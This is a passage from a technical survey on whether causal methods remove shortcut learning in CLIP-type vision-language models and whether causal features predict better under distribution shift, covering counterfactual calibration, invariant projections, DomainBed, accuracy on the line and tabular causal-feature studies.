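Now suppose shape agrees with the label 90% of the time and colour 80%. The first model would rely on shape, the split would make shape look unstable, and IRM would keep colour. This inference therefore works only if the first model relies on the shortcut, and a user who knows that already knows a good deal about the shortcut. The split also breaks Peters and colleagues' rule, because it depends on whether the first model was right, which depends on the label. A CLIP-type model also serves many tasks, and a split that exposes the background as a shortcut for classifying birds may not help with hair colour or pneumonia.

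## The view that counterfactuals or recovered causes remove shortcuts

Counterfactual methods examine a single picture rather than comparing environments. They test whether the answer would change if, for example, the gull in it stood in front of a lake. Related methods try to recover the hidden factors behind a picture, such as the kind of bird and the scenery, and to classify with only some of them.

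For CLIP-type models, most of these methods change the embedding, not the image. Whether they count as causal depends largely on whether the new embedding matches the one an edited image would have produced.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues call a predictor $f$ counterfactually invariant to a feature $Z$ if changing only that feature never changes the prediction:

$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all } z,z'$$

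Testing this directly requires two versions of every picture, and most datasets have only one. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out which properties such a predictor must have in ordinary data. These properties depend on the direction of cause and effect.

In bird photographs, the label causes the features. A counterfactually invariant model uses only the parts of the picture that the background doesn't affect. Among birds of one kind, those parts have nothing to do with the background, so

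$$f(X)\perp Z\mid Y$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". The model must answer "waterbird" as often for waterbirds on land as for waterbirds on water, and the same holds for landbirds.

In other tasks, the features cause the label. Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading it, so the text influences the label. Let $Z$ be whether the reviewer liked the product, and suppose it correlates with the votes only because both depend on the type of product. If the type of product doesn't affect the rest of the text, the condition becomes

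$$f(X)\perp Z$$

The model must now predict "helpful" equally often for pleased and displeased reviewers, without regard to the actual votes. If the correlation is purely spurious and comes from selection rather than a confounder, the condition for the bird photographs also applies to the reviews.

Training with the wrong condition can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, with 95% of waterbirds pictured on water and 95% of landbirds on land. A perfect classifier would answer "waterbird" for 95% of the pictures with water and 5% of those with land. The condition for reviews requires a model to answer "waterbird" equally often on both backgrounds, and no model that meets it can be more than 55% accurate on this dataset.

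The condition for birds can also lead to the opposite mistake, where it would push training away from a model that correctly ignores the reviewer's opinion. Suppose that half of all reviews are detailed, and that pleased and displeased reviewers write detailed ones equally often. Readers find 90% of the detailed reviews by pleased reviewers helpful and 60% of those by displeased reviewers. For short reviews, the figures are 40% and 10%. A model that predicts "helpful" for every detailed review and no short ones doesn't use the reviewer's opinion. Yet among the helpful reviews, it predicts "helpful" for 69% of those by pleased reviewers and 86% of those by displeased ones, which violates the condition.

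Meeting the right condition doesn't guarantee invariance either. Suppose half the waterbirds are gulls, which a model recognises only on water, and half are ducks, which it recognises only on land. The model is right for 50% of waterbirds on each background, so it meets the condition, even though changing the background changes its answer for every waterbird.

Enforcing either condition also takes labelled examples with known values of $Z$, which the user of a zero-shot model doesn't have.

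### Counterfactual embeddings

*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* estimates the missing pictures inside CLIP's embedding space, so it needs no labels. The image encoder must be a vision transformer.

1. Split the image embedding $h$ into contributions from the patches of the picture. This ignores some parts of the encoder, which seems safe. When the researchers replaced those parts with their averages in a ViT-B/16, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 68.6% to 67.1%.
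2. Compare each patch's contribution with every class prompt. A patch that resembles a class counts towards the object, and a patch that resembles no class counts towards the background.
3. Average the background patches into one embedding, $b$. For each of the five likeliest classes $c$, average the matching object patches into an embedding $o_c$.
4. Choose $M$ other scenes with embeddings $r_1,\dots,r_M$, preferring scenes unlike both the object and the original background.
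5. Blend the object with each scene: $\alpha o_c+(1-\alpha)r_m$, with $\alpha$ usually between 0.5 and 0.7.

Write $s(u,c)$ for the similarity between an embedding $u$ and the prompt for class $c$. The corrected score is

$$(1-\lambda)\big[s(h,c)-\hat\lambda\,s(b,c)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big[s(\alpha o_c+(1-\alpha)r_m,\,c)-\hat\lambda\,s(r_m,c)\big]$$

The first bracket subtracts the score the background would get alone. In an invented example, a gull in a forest scores 0.24 for "waterbird" and 0.26 for "landbird", and the forest alone scores 0.15 and 0.20. The corrected scores are 0.09 and 0.06, so the answer changes from "landbird" to "waterbird".

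The sum over scenes represents the intervention, the gull in many other places. But it does less than the description suggests. The researchers normally set $\hat\lambda$ to 1. If one ignores the rescaling of embeddings to length 1, each term in the sum is then

$$\alpha\big[s(o_c,c)-s(r_m,c)\big]$$

This is the object's score minus the new scene's score, times a constant. The gull and the new scene never interact, so only the average scene matters, and the sum mostly corrects for how much scenery in general raises each class's score. That may be useful, but a real picture of a gull in a new place could show effects the sum can't reproduce, such as the bird being hard to see against pale sand.

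Another weakness of step 2 is that it uses CLIP itself to identify background patches, based on their resemblance to the classes. If CLIP associates water with "waterbird", a patch of water may be counted as part of the object. The method could therefore miss part of the background where the shortcut is strongest.

### Results of the counterfactual correction

The researchers tried three sources of scenes: photographs from the Places collection, the estimated backgrounds of other test images, and 400 descriptions written by a language model. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for CLIP models trained on LAION-2B.

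| Encoder | Before | Scene photographs | Other test images | Written scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 34.6% | 79.2% | 71.8% | 65.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 50.9% | 70.9% | 82.7% | 67.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | 52.5% | 82.1% | 85.7% | 80.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 41.3% | 63.4% | 67.5% | 68.4% |

These gains are large, and they don't come only from a general shift towards one answer. With ViT-L/14 and scene photographs, accuracy on landbirds had been 43 points lower on water than on land, and the correction removed this gap. Accuracy on waterbirds had been higher on water (92.5%) than on land (71.0%), but after the correction it was slightly higher on land (86.8%) than on water (82.1%). With ViT-H/14, the correction also reversed the effect of the background on waterbirds, leaving accuracy 10 points higher on land than on water.

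The scenes matter, because when the researchers used random vectors instead, average accuracy rose slightly for two encoders and fell by 8 and 17 points for the others. But they chose the Places categories by hand after looking at the backgrounds in each benchmark. The 16 categories for Waterbirds include bamboo forest, broadleaf forest and natural lakes, all of which Sagawa and colleagues used to build that benchmark. The figures also come from the best round of experiments, so a new user should expect somewhat worse results.

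The results on UrbanCars were less favourable. With ViT-B/16 and written scenes, the correction raised accuracy from 82.0% to 89.6% when everything in the picture matched the type of car, and from 37.2% to 48.0% when the background didn't. But the gap due to the background shrank only from 44.8 to 41.6 points, and with ViT-L/14 it grew from 47.6 to 52.4. Accuracy with a misleading background never exceeded 50%, the level expected from guessing, for any of the four encoders or three sources of scenes.

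The effect on gender gaps varies too. On a gender-balanced set of everyday photographs, written scenes cut the accuracy gap between pictures of men and women from 6.2 to 0.8 points with ViT-B/16, but only from 6.0 to 4.8 with ViT-B/32.

### What would make the estimate causal

The paper justifies its average over scenes with a standard formula from causal inference, the back-door adjustment:

$$P(Y=c\mid do(X=x))=\sum_{m}P(Y=c\mid X=x,\,Z=z_m)\,P(Z=z_m)$$

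Here $X$ is the object, $Z$ is the scene and $Y$ is the model's answer. The formula weights each scene by how common it is overall, rather than by how common it is behind gulls. It gives the object's effect on the answer only if the scene accounts for every non-causal link between the two. That is doubtful for natural photographs, where the animal's pose and size often change with the scene.

The method assumes that the patches separate the object from its surroundings, although a patch showing the gull's wing may already contain information about the forest from earlier layers. It also assumes that the blended embedding resembles the embedding of a real picture of that gull in that scene. According to the paper, the method's linear averages may overlook some spatial interactions, and the gains depend on suitable scenes.

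A researcher could check the blending directly by pasting a gull onto a new background, encoding the picture, and measuring how far its embedding lies from the blended one. Waterbirds includes the bird outlines needed to do this. Higher accuracy is only indirect evidence that the two embeddings are close.

### Recovering the invariant factors

In *Learning Invariant Causal Mechanism from Vision-Language Models*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025) look for a part of the embedding that stays the same across environments. They assume that hidden factors $z=(z_{\text{inv}},z_{\text{var}})$ produce each image. The label influences both parts, but the environment influences only $z_{\text{var}}$. For a bird, wing and beak shape belong to $z_{\text{inv}}$, while feather colour belongs to $z_{\text{var}}$ because it looks different at night.

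Their first result says that, under certain conditions, CLIP's embedding is an invertible linear mixture of all these factors:

$$\phi_I(x)=Az$$

The argument compares captions in pairs. CLIP gives a caption $t$ a probability proportional to $e^{\phi_I(x)\cdot\phi_T(t)}$. Suppose an ideal model has the same form, with the true factors $z$ as its image embedding and $v(t)$ as its text embedding. If the two models agree on how much likelier caption $t_a$ is than caption $t_b$, taking logarithms gives

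$$\big(\phi_T(t_a)-\phi_T(t_b)\big)\cdot\phi_I(x)=\big(v(t_a)-v(t_b)\big)\cdot z$$

Each pair of captions gives one linear equation. Enough different pairs give as many independent equations as the embedding has dimensions, and solving them yields $\phi_I(x)=Az$.

The result assumes much of its conclusion by taking as a premise that an ideal model of this form exists and has the true factors as its embedding. Song and colleagues take CLIP's strong performance as a sign that it meets the condition in practice. Even if it does, $A$ is unknown, so the result doesn't show which directions of the embedding belong to $z_{\text{inv}}$.

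For that they use pairs of examples in which $z_{\text{inv}}$ is the same and only $z_{\text{var}}$ differs. They call these interventional data. The right matrix $A_{\text{inv}}$, which extracts $z_{\text{inv}}$ from an embedding, must map the two members of a pair to the same point:

$$A_{\text{inv}}\big(\phi_I(x_1)-\phi_I(x_2)\big)=0$$

This condition is necessary but not sufficient. A matrix of zeros also meets it, as does a matrix that keeps a background feature that never changed within any pair. To single out $z_{\text{inv}}$, the pairs must together vary everything in $z_{\text{var}}$.

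Song and colleagues made pairs of images and pairs of text descriptions. For the image pairs, they changed the colours, removed colour, blurred or rotated the picture, or applied similar filters. For the text pairs, GPT-4o described each image and then rewrote the description, keeping the features that matter for the class and changing others, such as the background and lighting. One rewrite changed the painted background behind a dog from an earthy tone to sky blue.

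The image filters do intervene on the picture, but they don't replace the background, so a gull over a blurred grey sea is still over the sea. The rewritten captions can change the background, but then GPT-4o determines which features belong to the class, much as it identifies harmful features in some of the methods that make no causal claims.

### The projection behind the method

Once the pairs exist, the rest is linear algebra. Put the original embeddings in the rows of a matrix $H$ and their altered versions in the rows of $H'$. The method finds a matrix $P$ with perpendicular columns of length 1 that minimises

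$$\|H-HPP^\top\|^2+\lambda\,\|(H-H')P\|^2$$

The first term keeps as much of the original embeddings as possible, and the second penalises directions that change within pairs. The solution consists of the leading eigenvectors of

$$H^\top H-\lambda\,(H-H')^\top(H-H')$$

The method scores each direction by how much the embeddings vary along it, minus $\lambda$ times how much the edits change it. It keeps the highest-scoring directions (about 300 to 350 out of 512 worked best in one set of tests), projects the image and prompt embeddings onto them, and then compares images with prompts as usual.

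This is a projection like those that remove a background direction, except that the directions come from pairs of examples. The example below uses invented numbers and $\lambda=10$ to show how much the choice of edits matters.

| Direction | Variation between images | Change under colour edits | Score | Change under scenery edits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the bird | 1 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
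| Scenery | 4 | 0.01 | 3.9 | 3 | −26 |

When the edits change only colour, scenery ranks above the bird, and the method keeps it as "invariant". The method removes scenery first when the edits replace it. The causal information therefore comes from the edits, since the mathematics treats all pairs the same way.

### Results on Terra Incognita

Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras at four locations. Song and colleagues fitted the projection on three locations and tested on the fourth, using a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 encoder and both kinds of pairs.

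| Method | L100 | L38 | L43 | L46 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 52.0% | 20.4% | 32.8% | 31.6% | 34.2% |
| Zero-shot with projection | 60.8% | 47.3% | 53.5% | 48.4% | 52.5% |
| Linear classifier | 73.6% | 58.3% | 61.0% | 47.8% | 60.2% |
| Linear classifier with projection | 79.8% | 61.5% | 66.9% | 57.9% | 66.5% |

The zero-shot gain of 18 points is substantial, and the projection also raised accuracy on animals outside the training classes, from 34.5% to 50.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the other classes lowered accuracy on those animals to 24.6%. A linear classifier trained on photographs from the test location averaged 83.0%, so a large gap between locations remains.

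A control experiment suggests that the projection does more than add varied training data. A linear classifier trained on both the original and filtered images scored 60.5%, compared with 64.3% for a projection fitted to the same images.

It is less clear what the projection removed. The locations differ in lighting, vegetation and camera angle, and wildlife cameras often take black-and-white pictures at night. A projection that ignores colour could help a great deal with night pictures without changing the association between animals and vegetation. The image pairs alone gave 49.9% even though none of the filters replaces the background, which is consistent with this explanation. Swapping the vegetation behind the same animal would test it.

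Gains on four other collections were smaller. The largest of these in the main comparison, from 71.5% to 84.6% on pictures of office and household objects, is a mistake because 71.5% is the zero-shot score of a different encoder, a ResNet-50. The encoder used in the comparison scored 81.7% zero-shot, so the gain was 2.9 points instead of 13.1.

### What ideal contrastive training recovers

None of these corrections would be necessary if contrastive training already recovered the causes of the label. Several theoretical papers show that what it recovers depends on the captions.

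Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond DAGs* that web data have no single causal direction. Sometimes a person writes a caption for an existing photograph, and other times a person makes a picture to match an existing text. Their model therefore connects the image factors $z_x$ and the text factors $z_t$ with an undirected link. Other factors belong only to the image ($m_x$, such as visual noise) or only to the text ($m_t$, such as grammar).

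The main theorem assumes that $z_x$ is spread evenly over a sphere, that the text factors cluster around the matching image factors with density

$$p(z_t\mid z_x)\propto e^{k\,z_t\cdot z_x}$$

and that the image and the text each determine their own factors exactly. With unlimited data, the contrastive loss is then smallest when the model's own probabilities match this density. The model's probabilities depend on the products of its embeddings, so those products must follow $z_t\cdot z_x$. That forces the encoder to preserve angles, which means the embedding can only be a rotated or mirrored copy of the factors:

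$$\phi_I(x)=Az_x+c$$

where $A$ is an orthogonal matrix and $c$ a constant. The private factors drop out.

In simulations, the recovered factors fitted the true ones almost perfectly when the assumptions held ($R^2$ of 99.5%), and $R^2$ was still at least 88.5% with other distributions and spaces. But the assumptions exclude the correlations that cause shortcuts. If the factors are spread evenly over a sphere, as the theorem assumes, no two directions correlate. For example, if one direction represented the kind of bird and another the scenery, gulls would be as common in forests as at sea.

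The same problem affects the next step, which uses independent component analysis to separate the rotated mixture into single factors. Liu and colleagues state that this requires the factors to be mutually independent. When a linear classifier with two labelled examples per ImageNet class used the separated components of a ViT-B/16 model, its accuracy rose from 45.0% to 46.6%, and its average accuracy on four shifted test sets rose from 32.5% to 37.1%. These gains show that the components are useful for classification, but not that any of them is a cause.

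### Why "shared" does not mean "causal"

Training recovers the factors that pictures and captions share. Liu and colleagues give "object category or scene type" as examples of image factors with a counterpart in the text. If captions mention the sea, the sea is a shared factor, and an ideal model will represent it as faithfully as it represents the gull.

In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai and colleagues (2025) study captions that omit or misstate some factors. Under their assumptions, contrastive training captures exactly the factors that the captions neither omit nor misstate. A model therefore learns what caption writers tend to describe accurately, which need not be what defines a class.

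| | Core feature | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Captions mention it | The kind of bird | The sea behind it |
| Captions omit it | A detail of the bill that separates two similar gulls | The metal token in a chest X-ray |

Ideal training keeps everything in the first row and loses everything in the second. This is good for the X-ray token but bad for the bill, and it doesn't prevent a shortcut based on the sea.

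In practice, the learned representation can include the background even when captions don't mention it. The theorems assume that the picture determines every factor exactly, so an ideal encoder can always identify the kind of bird and gains nothing from the water. A real encoder may have trouble identifying a small or distant bird, and then the water helps match the picture to its caption. The theorem in which contrastive training learns to rely on the spurious feature also depends on noise in the core feature.

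### The claimed link between CLIP and IRM

*A Causal Marriage between VLM and IRM from Understanding to Reasoning* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) connects CLIP's training to IRM's search for features whose best classifier is the same in every environment. It builds on a result that ideal contrastive training recovers, word by word, the factors shared by images and texts.

Even under the paper's own conditions, recovering the shared factors is not enough to remove shortcuts. For a given list of classes, the shared factors must split into two parts, $z_{\text{cls}}$ for the class and $z_{\text{env}}$ for the environment, and the words of the prompt other than the class name must depend on $z_{\text{env}}$. So the shared factors can include the environment, as the sea example suggests. The claimed equivalence with IRM applies to a modified kind of training, which uses a list of class words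 and a list of environment words. It deletes the environment words from the captions, so that "a gull on the sea" becomes "a gull".

Deleting words from the captions doesn't change the photographs, so water in a photograph can still help a model match it to its caption, just as colour did in ColoredCOCO when the captions named only the object.

The proof has a gap at the same point. The theorem allows only encoders that are optimal for ordinary contrastive training, and these recover all the shared factors, including $z_{\text{env}}$. It is hard to see how a second objective could remove the environment when the first requires the encoder to keep it. One direction of the proof also has the classification loss go to zero in every environment. A classifier that makes no errors in any environment is optimal in all of them, which satisfies IRM's condition, but such a model has no shortcut problem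 to fix.

In practice, Chen and colleagues dropped the strict constraint and added the two losses. They continued training CLIP on web data with the edited captions and tested it without task-specific training on five image collections from different domains. A model with a ViT-L/14 encoder averaged 88.0%, against 84.4% for the CLIP model in their comparison (the published average for CLIP, 83.4%, doesn't match its five scores). The gain was nearly 10 points on one collection and 0.9 to 3.1 points on the others.

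The improvement may be real but not come from invariance. The edited captions name the class more directly, and extra training on such captions could help by itself. In the same comparison, IRM trained in the usual way averaged 71.6%, while standard training averaged 71.8%. A link to IRM would therefore not explain the gain even if the proof were sound.

### Edits that are real interventions

Some methods in this field describe almost any change as an intervention. The counterfactual calibration paper, for example, treats adding "in a forest" to a prompt as intervening on the scene. This changes the text that CLIP compares with the picture, but not the picture itself. The paper's albatross example shows the difference. An accurate description of the scene led to the right answer, a vague one helped only partly, and wrong ones could make the prediction worse.

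An actual intervention changes the input and runs the model again. Erasing the frisbee from a photograph of dogs is one, and so is adding firemen to a picture of a peafowl. UNMASK (2026) does this with text, editing the texts to verify a suspected shortcut. The natural measure is the share of examples for which the answer changes:

$$F=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(X_i(a))\ne f(X_i(a'))\big]$$

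A counterfactually invariant model has $F=0$. Measuring $F$ can reveal a dependence that accuracy does not show. If moving 100 birds from a lake to a forest turns 10 right answers into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same but $F$ is 20%.

Some of those changes may come from the editing itself. A second edit that should make no difference, such as replacing one lake with another, gives a baseline. If it changes 6% of the answers, the move to the forest accounts for roughly 14 of the 20 percentage points.

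The edit must also leave the true label unchanged. Replacing one actor's name with another in a film review normally does, but deleting "never" from a sentence may reverse its meaning, in which case the model is right to change its answer. A low $F$ for one edit is also weak evidence about other edits, because a model can ignore the change from lake to forest and still make mistakes when firemen appear.

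## Whether causal features predict better in new settings

Comparing environments and recovering hidden causes rest on the same expectation, that a model using the causes of a label will do better in a new setting than one using everything that correlates with it. The theorem behind this expectation concerns the worst case. Suppose the label $Y$ follows from its causes by a fixed rule, the data include all of those causes, and a new setting may change the features by any amount but not the rule. Let $\mathcal{Q}$ be the set of all distributions that such changes can produce, and $\ell$ the loss. The predictor built on the causes is then

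$$\theta_{\text{causal}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(Y,f_\theta(X))\big]$$

No other predictor has a smaller worst-case error than the causal predictor. But at the next hospital or camera site, a model that also uses non-causal features, such as a side effect of the disease, may well be more accurate. Whether real settings differ enough to make the causal predictor more accurate is an empirical question, and the early evidence suggested that they do not.

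### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for training on several environments and predicting in a new one, each tested with different networks, datasets and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods, including standard training and IRM, under equal conditions. Its testbed, DomainBed, has seven image collections, each with several environments, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one environment, trained on the others, and repeated this for every environment. They tried 20 random tuning settings for each method and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

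Standard training averaged 67.0%, IRM 66.0% and the best method 67.2% when settings were chosen by accuracy in the training environments. Standard training also beat the best published results on all four collections where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them, probably because they used a larger network, stronger data augmentation and more careful tuning than earlier work. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) says DomainBed revealed that most earlier gains came from inconsistent evaluation.

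On Coloured MNIST, the result depended on how they chose the settings.

| Settings chosen by accuracy in | Standard training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| The training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| A training environment left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| The test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM clearly leads only in the last row, which uses information that a real user lacks. This makes sense because validation images from the training environments contain the same link between colour and label as the training images. Choosing the model that is most accurate on them therefore favours settings under which IRM keeps relying on colour.

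Coloured MNIST is also the only one of the seven collections in which the environment changes how the image relates to the label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in the other six, the environment changes how the images look but probably not their correct labels. DomainBed therefore mostly tested whether models work on new styles and places. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves doubted that these were the right datasets, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would label a few.

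### Accuracy on the line

A year later, *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 3,000 models on familiar and shifted data and plotted one accuracy against the other. With both accuracies rescaled by $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, the points fell close to a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, and 98.4% for models tested on satellite images from later years. For wildlife cameras at new sites, it explained 88.1% for models pretrained on ImageNet but only 53.6% for models trained from scratch.

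All these models could still lose accuracy under the shift, but the line means that the better model on familiar data was nearly always better on shifted data too. Harmful shortcuts should produce the opposite pattern, because a model that uses one gains accuracy on familiar data and loses accuracy elsewhere. Many researchers therefore took the line as a sign that such shortcuts are rare.

Miller and colleagues also offered a theory. In their model, each class has normally distributed features in $d$ dimensions, and the shift rescales the class means and noise and pushes the means in a random direction. For a linear classifier $\theta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

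$$\Big|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(\theta))-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(\theta))\Big|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

Here $\alpha$ rescales the class means, $\gamma$ rescales the noise, $\sigma$ is the original noise and $\beta$ is the size of the random push. With $\beta=0.5$, $\gamma=\sigma=1$ and 100,000 dimensions, the right-hand side is about 0.004 at 95% probability, so the classifiers lie almost exactly on a line. In that many dimensions, a random push is nearly at right angles to whatever direction a model uses.

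A shift that breaks a shortcut is different because it changes a feature that models have learned to rely on. Miller and colleagues say the line can break down if an adversary who knows the models picks the direction of the shift. Their theorem therefore explains why accuracy stays on the line when the shift is unrelated to what the models learned, but it doesn't establish how often that is the case.

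They also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored from 50% to 95% at a new one. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found cases on Camelyon17 and four of five other datasets where models that were more accurate on familiar data were less accurate under shift. Shortcuts are one possible cause of such a reversal. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause one.

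### Sixteen tasks with named features

Nobody can list the causal features in a photograph. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) instead used tables of data about people, where every column has a name and one can look up what is known about its effects. They chose 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks, such as whether someone has diabetes, is unemployed or will die in hospital. Each task came with natural domains, which are the equivalent of environments. Nastl and Hardt sorted the columns as follows.

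- **Causal:** the feature almost certainly affects the label, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- **Arguably causal:** all of the causal features, plus those that affect the label but may also be affected by it, and those that plausibly affect it.
- **Anti-causal:** the label almost certainly affects the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue for.

For diabetes, the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Diet and obesity were arguably causal. They influence the risk of diabetes, but people also change how they eat after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal. The table shows the number of features for some of the tasks.

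| Task | All | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 | – |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted trees, neural networks and methods designed for robustness. They tuned every model in the familiar domains and tested it in both familiar and new ones. The main results came from 42,000 models.

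Using all the features gave the highest accuracy in both familiar and new domains in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. The arguably causal features came next and the causal features last. Accuracy also dropped significantly less between domains with all the features than with the causal features in seven tasks. The drop was smaller with the causal features only for hospital mortality, where the causal model predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

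The conservative causal set is a weak basis for comparison. Five columns out of 7,491 hold little information about who will die in hospital, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the causal models did little more than predict the majority class. In some tasks the larger set is too close to the full set to test a difference, since 39 of the 40 sepsis features are arguably causal. The diabetes, income and voting tasks are more informative because about a third of their columns fall outside the larger set. Even there, including those columns did not make predictions worse in new domains.

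Five tasks had anti-causal features, and the most surprising result is that adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five. On their own, the anti-causal features predicted no better than a constant guess in familiar domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in new ones.

### Causal methods and causal discovery on the same tasks

Nastl and Hardt also tested IRM and four related methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains. None did better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features, so these results don't support the objection that an algorithm would have picked better columns than they did.

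Causal discovery algorithms, which try to infer the causal graph from the data, often found no causes. Invariant causal prediction found at least one cause in one of six tasks, and an older algorithm called PC did so in 4 of 14. PC identified the number of weeks someone had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though the number of weeks looks more like an effect. Where the algorithms found causes, models using only those features were less accurate than models using the arguably causal ones.

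Nastl and Hardt then trained another 468,000 models to check whether misclassifying a few features as causal or non-causal could explain the results. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the larger set, and tried 500 random subsets of the columns in every task. Subsets beat the full set in new domains in only one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. The random subsets that did so all left out the skill being tested, such as rounding. That skill is about as clear a cause as any in the study, so the exception doesn't support the claim that causal features predict better in new settings.

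They accept the worst-case theorem but question whether its assumptions are realistic for data like these. They point out that social scientists would not expect causal effects to be the same everywhere. For example, smaller classes seem to have improved teaching much more in Tennessee than in California. They also suggest why using all the features works. If two domains differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best classifier for one is also the best for the other, so it helps to approximate that classifier as closely as possible.

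*When Shift Happens* (2025) tested whether standard methods do well on tables because most columns are causes of the label. It used 50 artificial features and varied the mix of causes and effects of the label. Standard methods still did well when effects were included, although no method was best in every case.

### The reply: some of the causes were unstable

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examines three of the tasks where causal features had done worst compared with all features. Nastl and Hardt had published plots of how much each feature's relation to the label changed between domains. This relation changed most for many of the features they had called causal, including place of birth and race when predicting income, and age when predicting public health insurance. It barely changed for many of the other features.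 Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified these features or missed hidden confounders. Either way, the assumptions of the theory failed, so a model with all the features could benefit from the stable non-causal ones.

This diagnosis seems right, but the relation between a single feature and the label can change even when the full causal rule doesn't. Suppose income depends on age and education in the same way in two states, but older people are less educated in one of them. Age alone will then predict income differently in the two states, although it is a cause of income in both.

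The reply also weakens the case for using causal features. Machlanski and colleagues fault the study for not checking how stable the features were before using them, but someone who can check that can keep the stable features without knowing which ones are causes.

To show when causal features do win, they simulated data with one causal feature $x$ and several non-causal features. With a single non-causal feature $r$, the simplest version is

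$$y=x+s\,r+\varepsilon$$

where $x$, $r$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The number $s$ is the strength of the link between $r$ and the label. It is 1 in training and may differ in a new setting. A model trained on both features learns $\hat y=x+r$, and a model trained on the causal feature alone learns $\hat y=x$. Their expected squared errors in the new setting are

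$$1+(s-1)^2\quad\text{(both features)},\qquad 1+s^2\quad\text{(causal only)}$$

The last column of the table adds a compromise that gives $r$ half its weight, $\hat y=x+0.5\,r$.

| Link in the new setting, $s$ | Both features | Causal only | Half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 0 (gone) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
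| −1 (reversed) | 5.00 | 2.00 | 3.25 |

The causal model predicts better than the model with both features only when $s$ falls below 0.5, meaning that the link has lost more than half its strength. If the link reverses completely, using it greatly increases the error, and the worst-case theorem guards against this kind of case. Someone who expects $s$ to stay between 0 and 1 would do better with the compromise, whose error never exceeds 1.25 in that range, while each of the other two can reach 2.

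This arithmetic does not depend on $x$ being a cause. In the equation, $r$ enters in the same way as $x$, except that the coefficient of $r$ changes. If the coefficient of $x$ changed instead, it would be better to drop the cause under a large shift. The better choice depends on which coefficient is stable, so causal knowledge helps only as far as it predicts which relationships are stable.

*CAFE* (2026) builds new columns from existing ones, guided by an approximate causal graph. On US census data, its models kept 91.4% to 95.2% of their performance when moved from California to Texas, from California to Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three shifts, a rival method guided by correlations did worse than the original columns. This suggests that building new features from correlations can hurt performance in new settings. It doesn't contradict Nastl and Hardt, who tested whether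 to discard the non-causal columns.

### Tests that can reveal a shortcut

The same small model explains accuracy on the line. Suppose a series of models $\hat y=x+w\,r$ rely on $r$ to different degrees, from $w=0$ to $w=1$. Their error in the training setting is $1+(1-w)^2$, so models that rely on $r$ more always do better there. If $s$ is 0.9 in the new setting, the error falls from 1.81 at $w=0$ to 1.01 at $w=1$, so the models that did better in training mostly still do better. If $s$ is −1, the error rises from 2 to 5 and the ranking reverses. Testing in a setting where $s$ is 0.9 therefore cannot show that relying on $r$ is risky.

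Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks are of the first kind. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), gives one such condition, which is that the non-causal correlations must reverse in the new setting or their signal must become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. In the example above, this means $s$ must be below 0.5.

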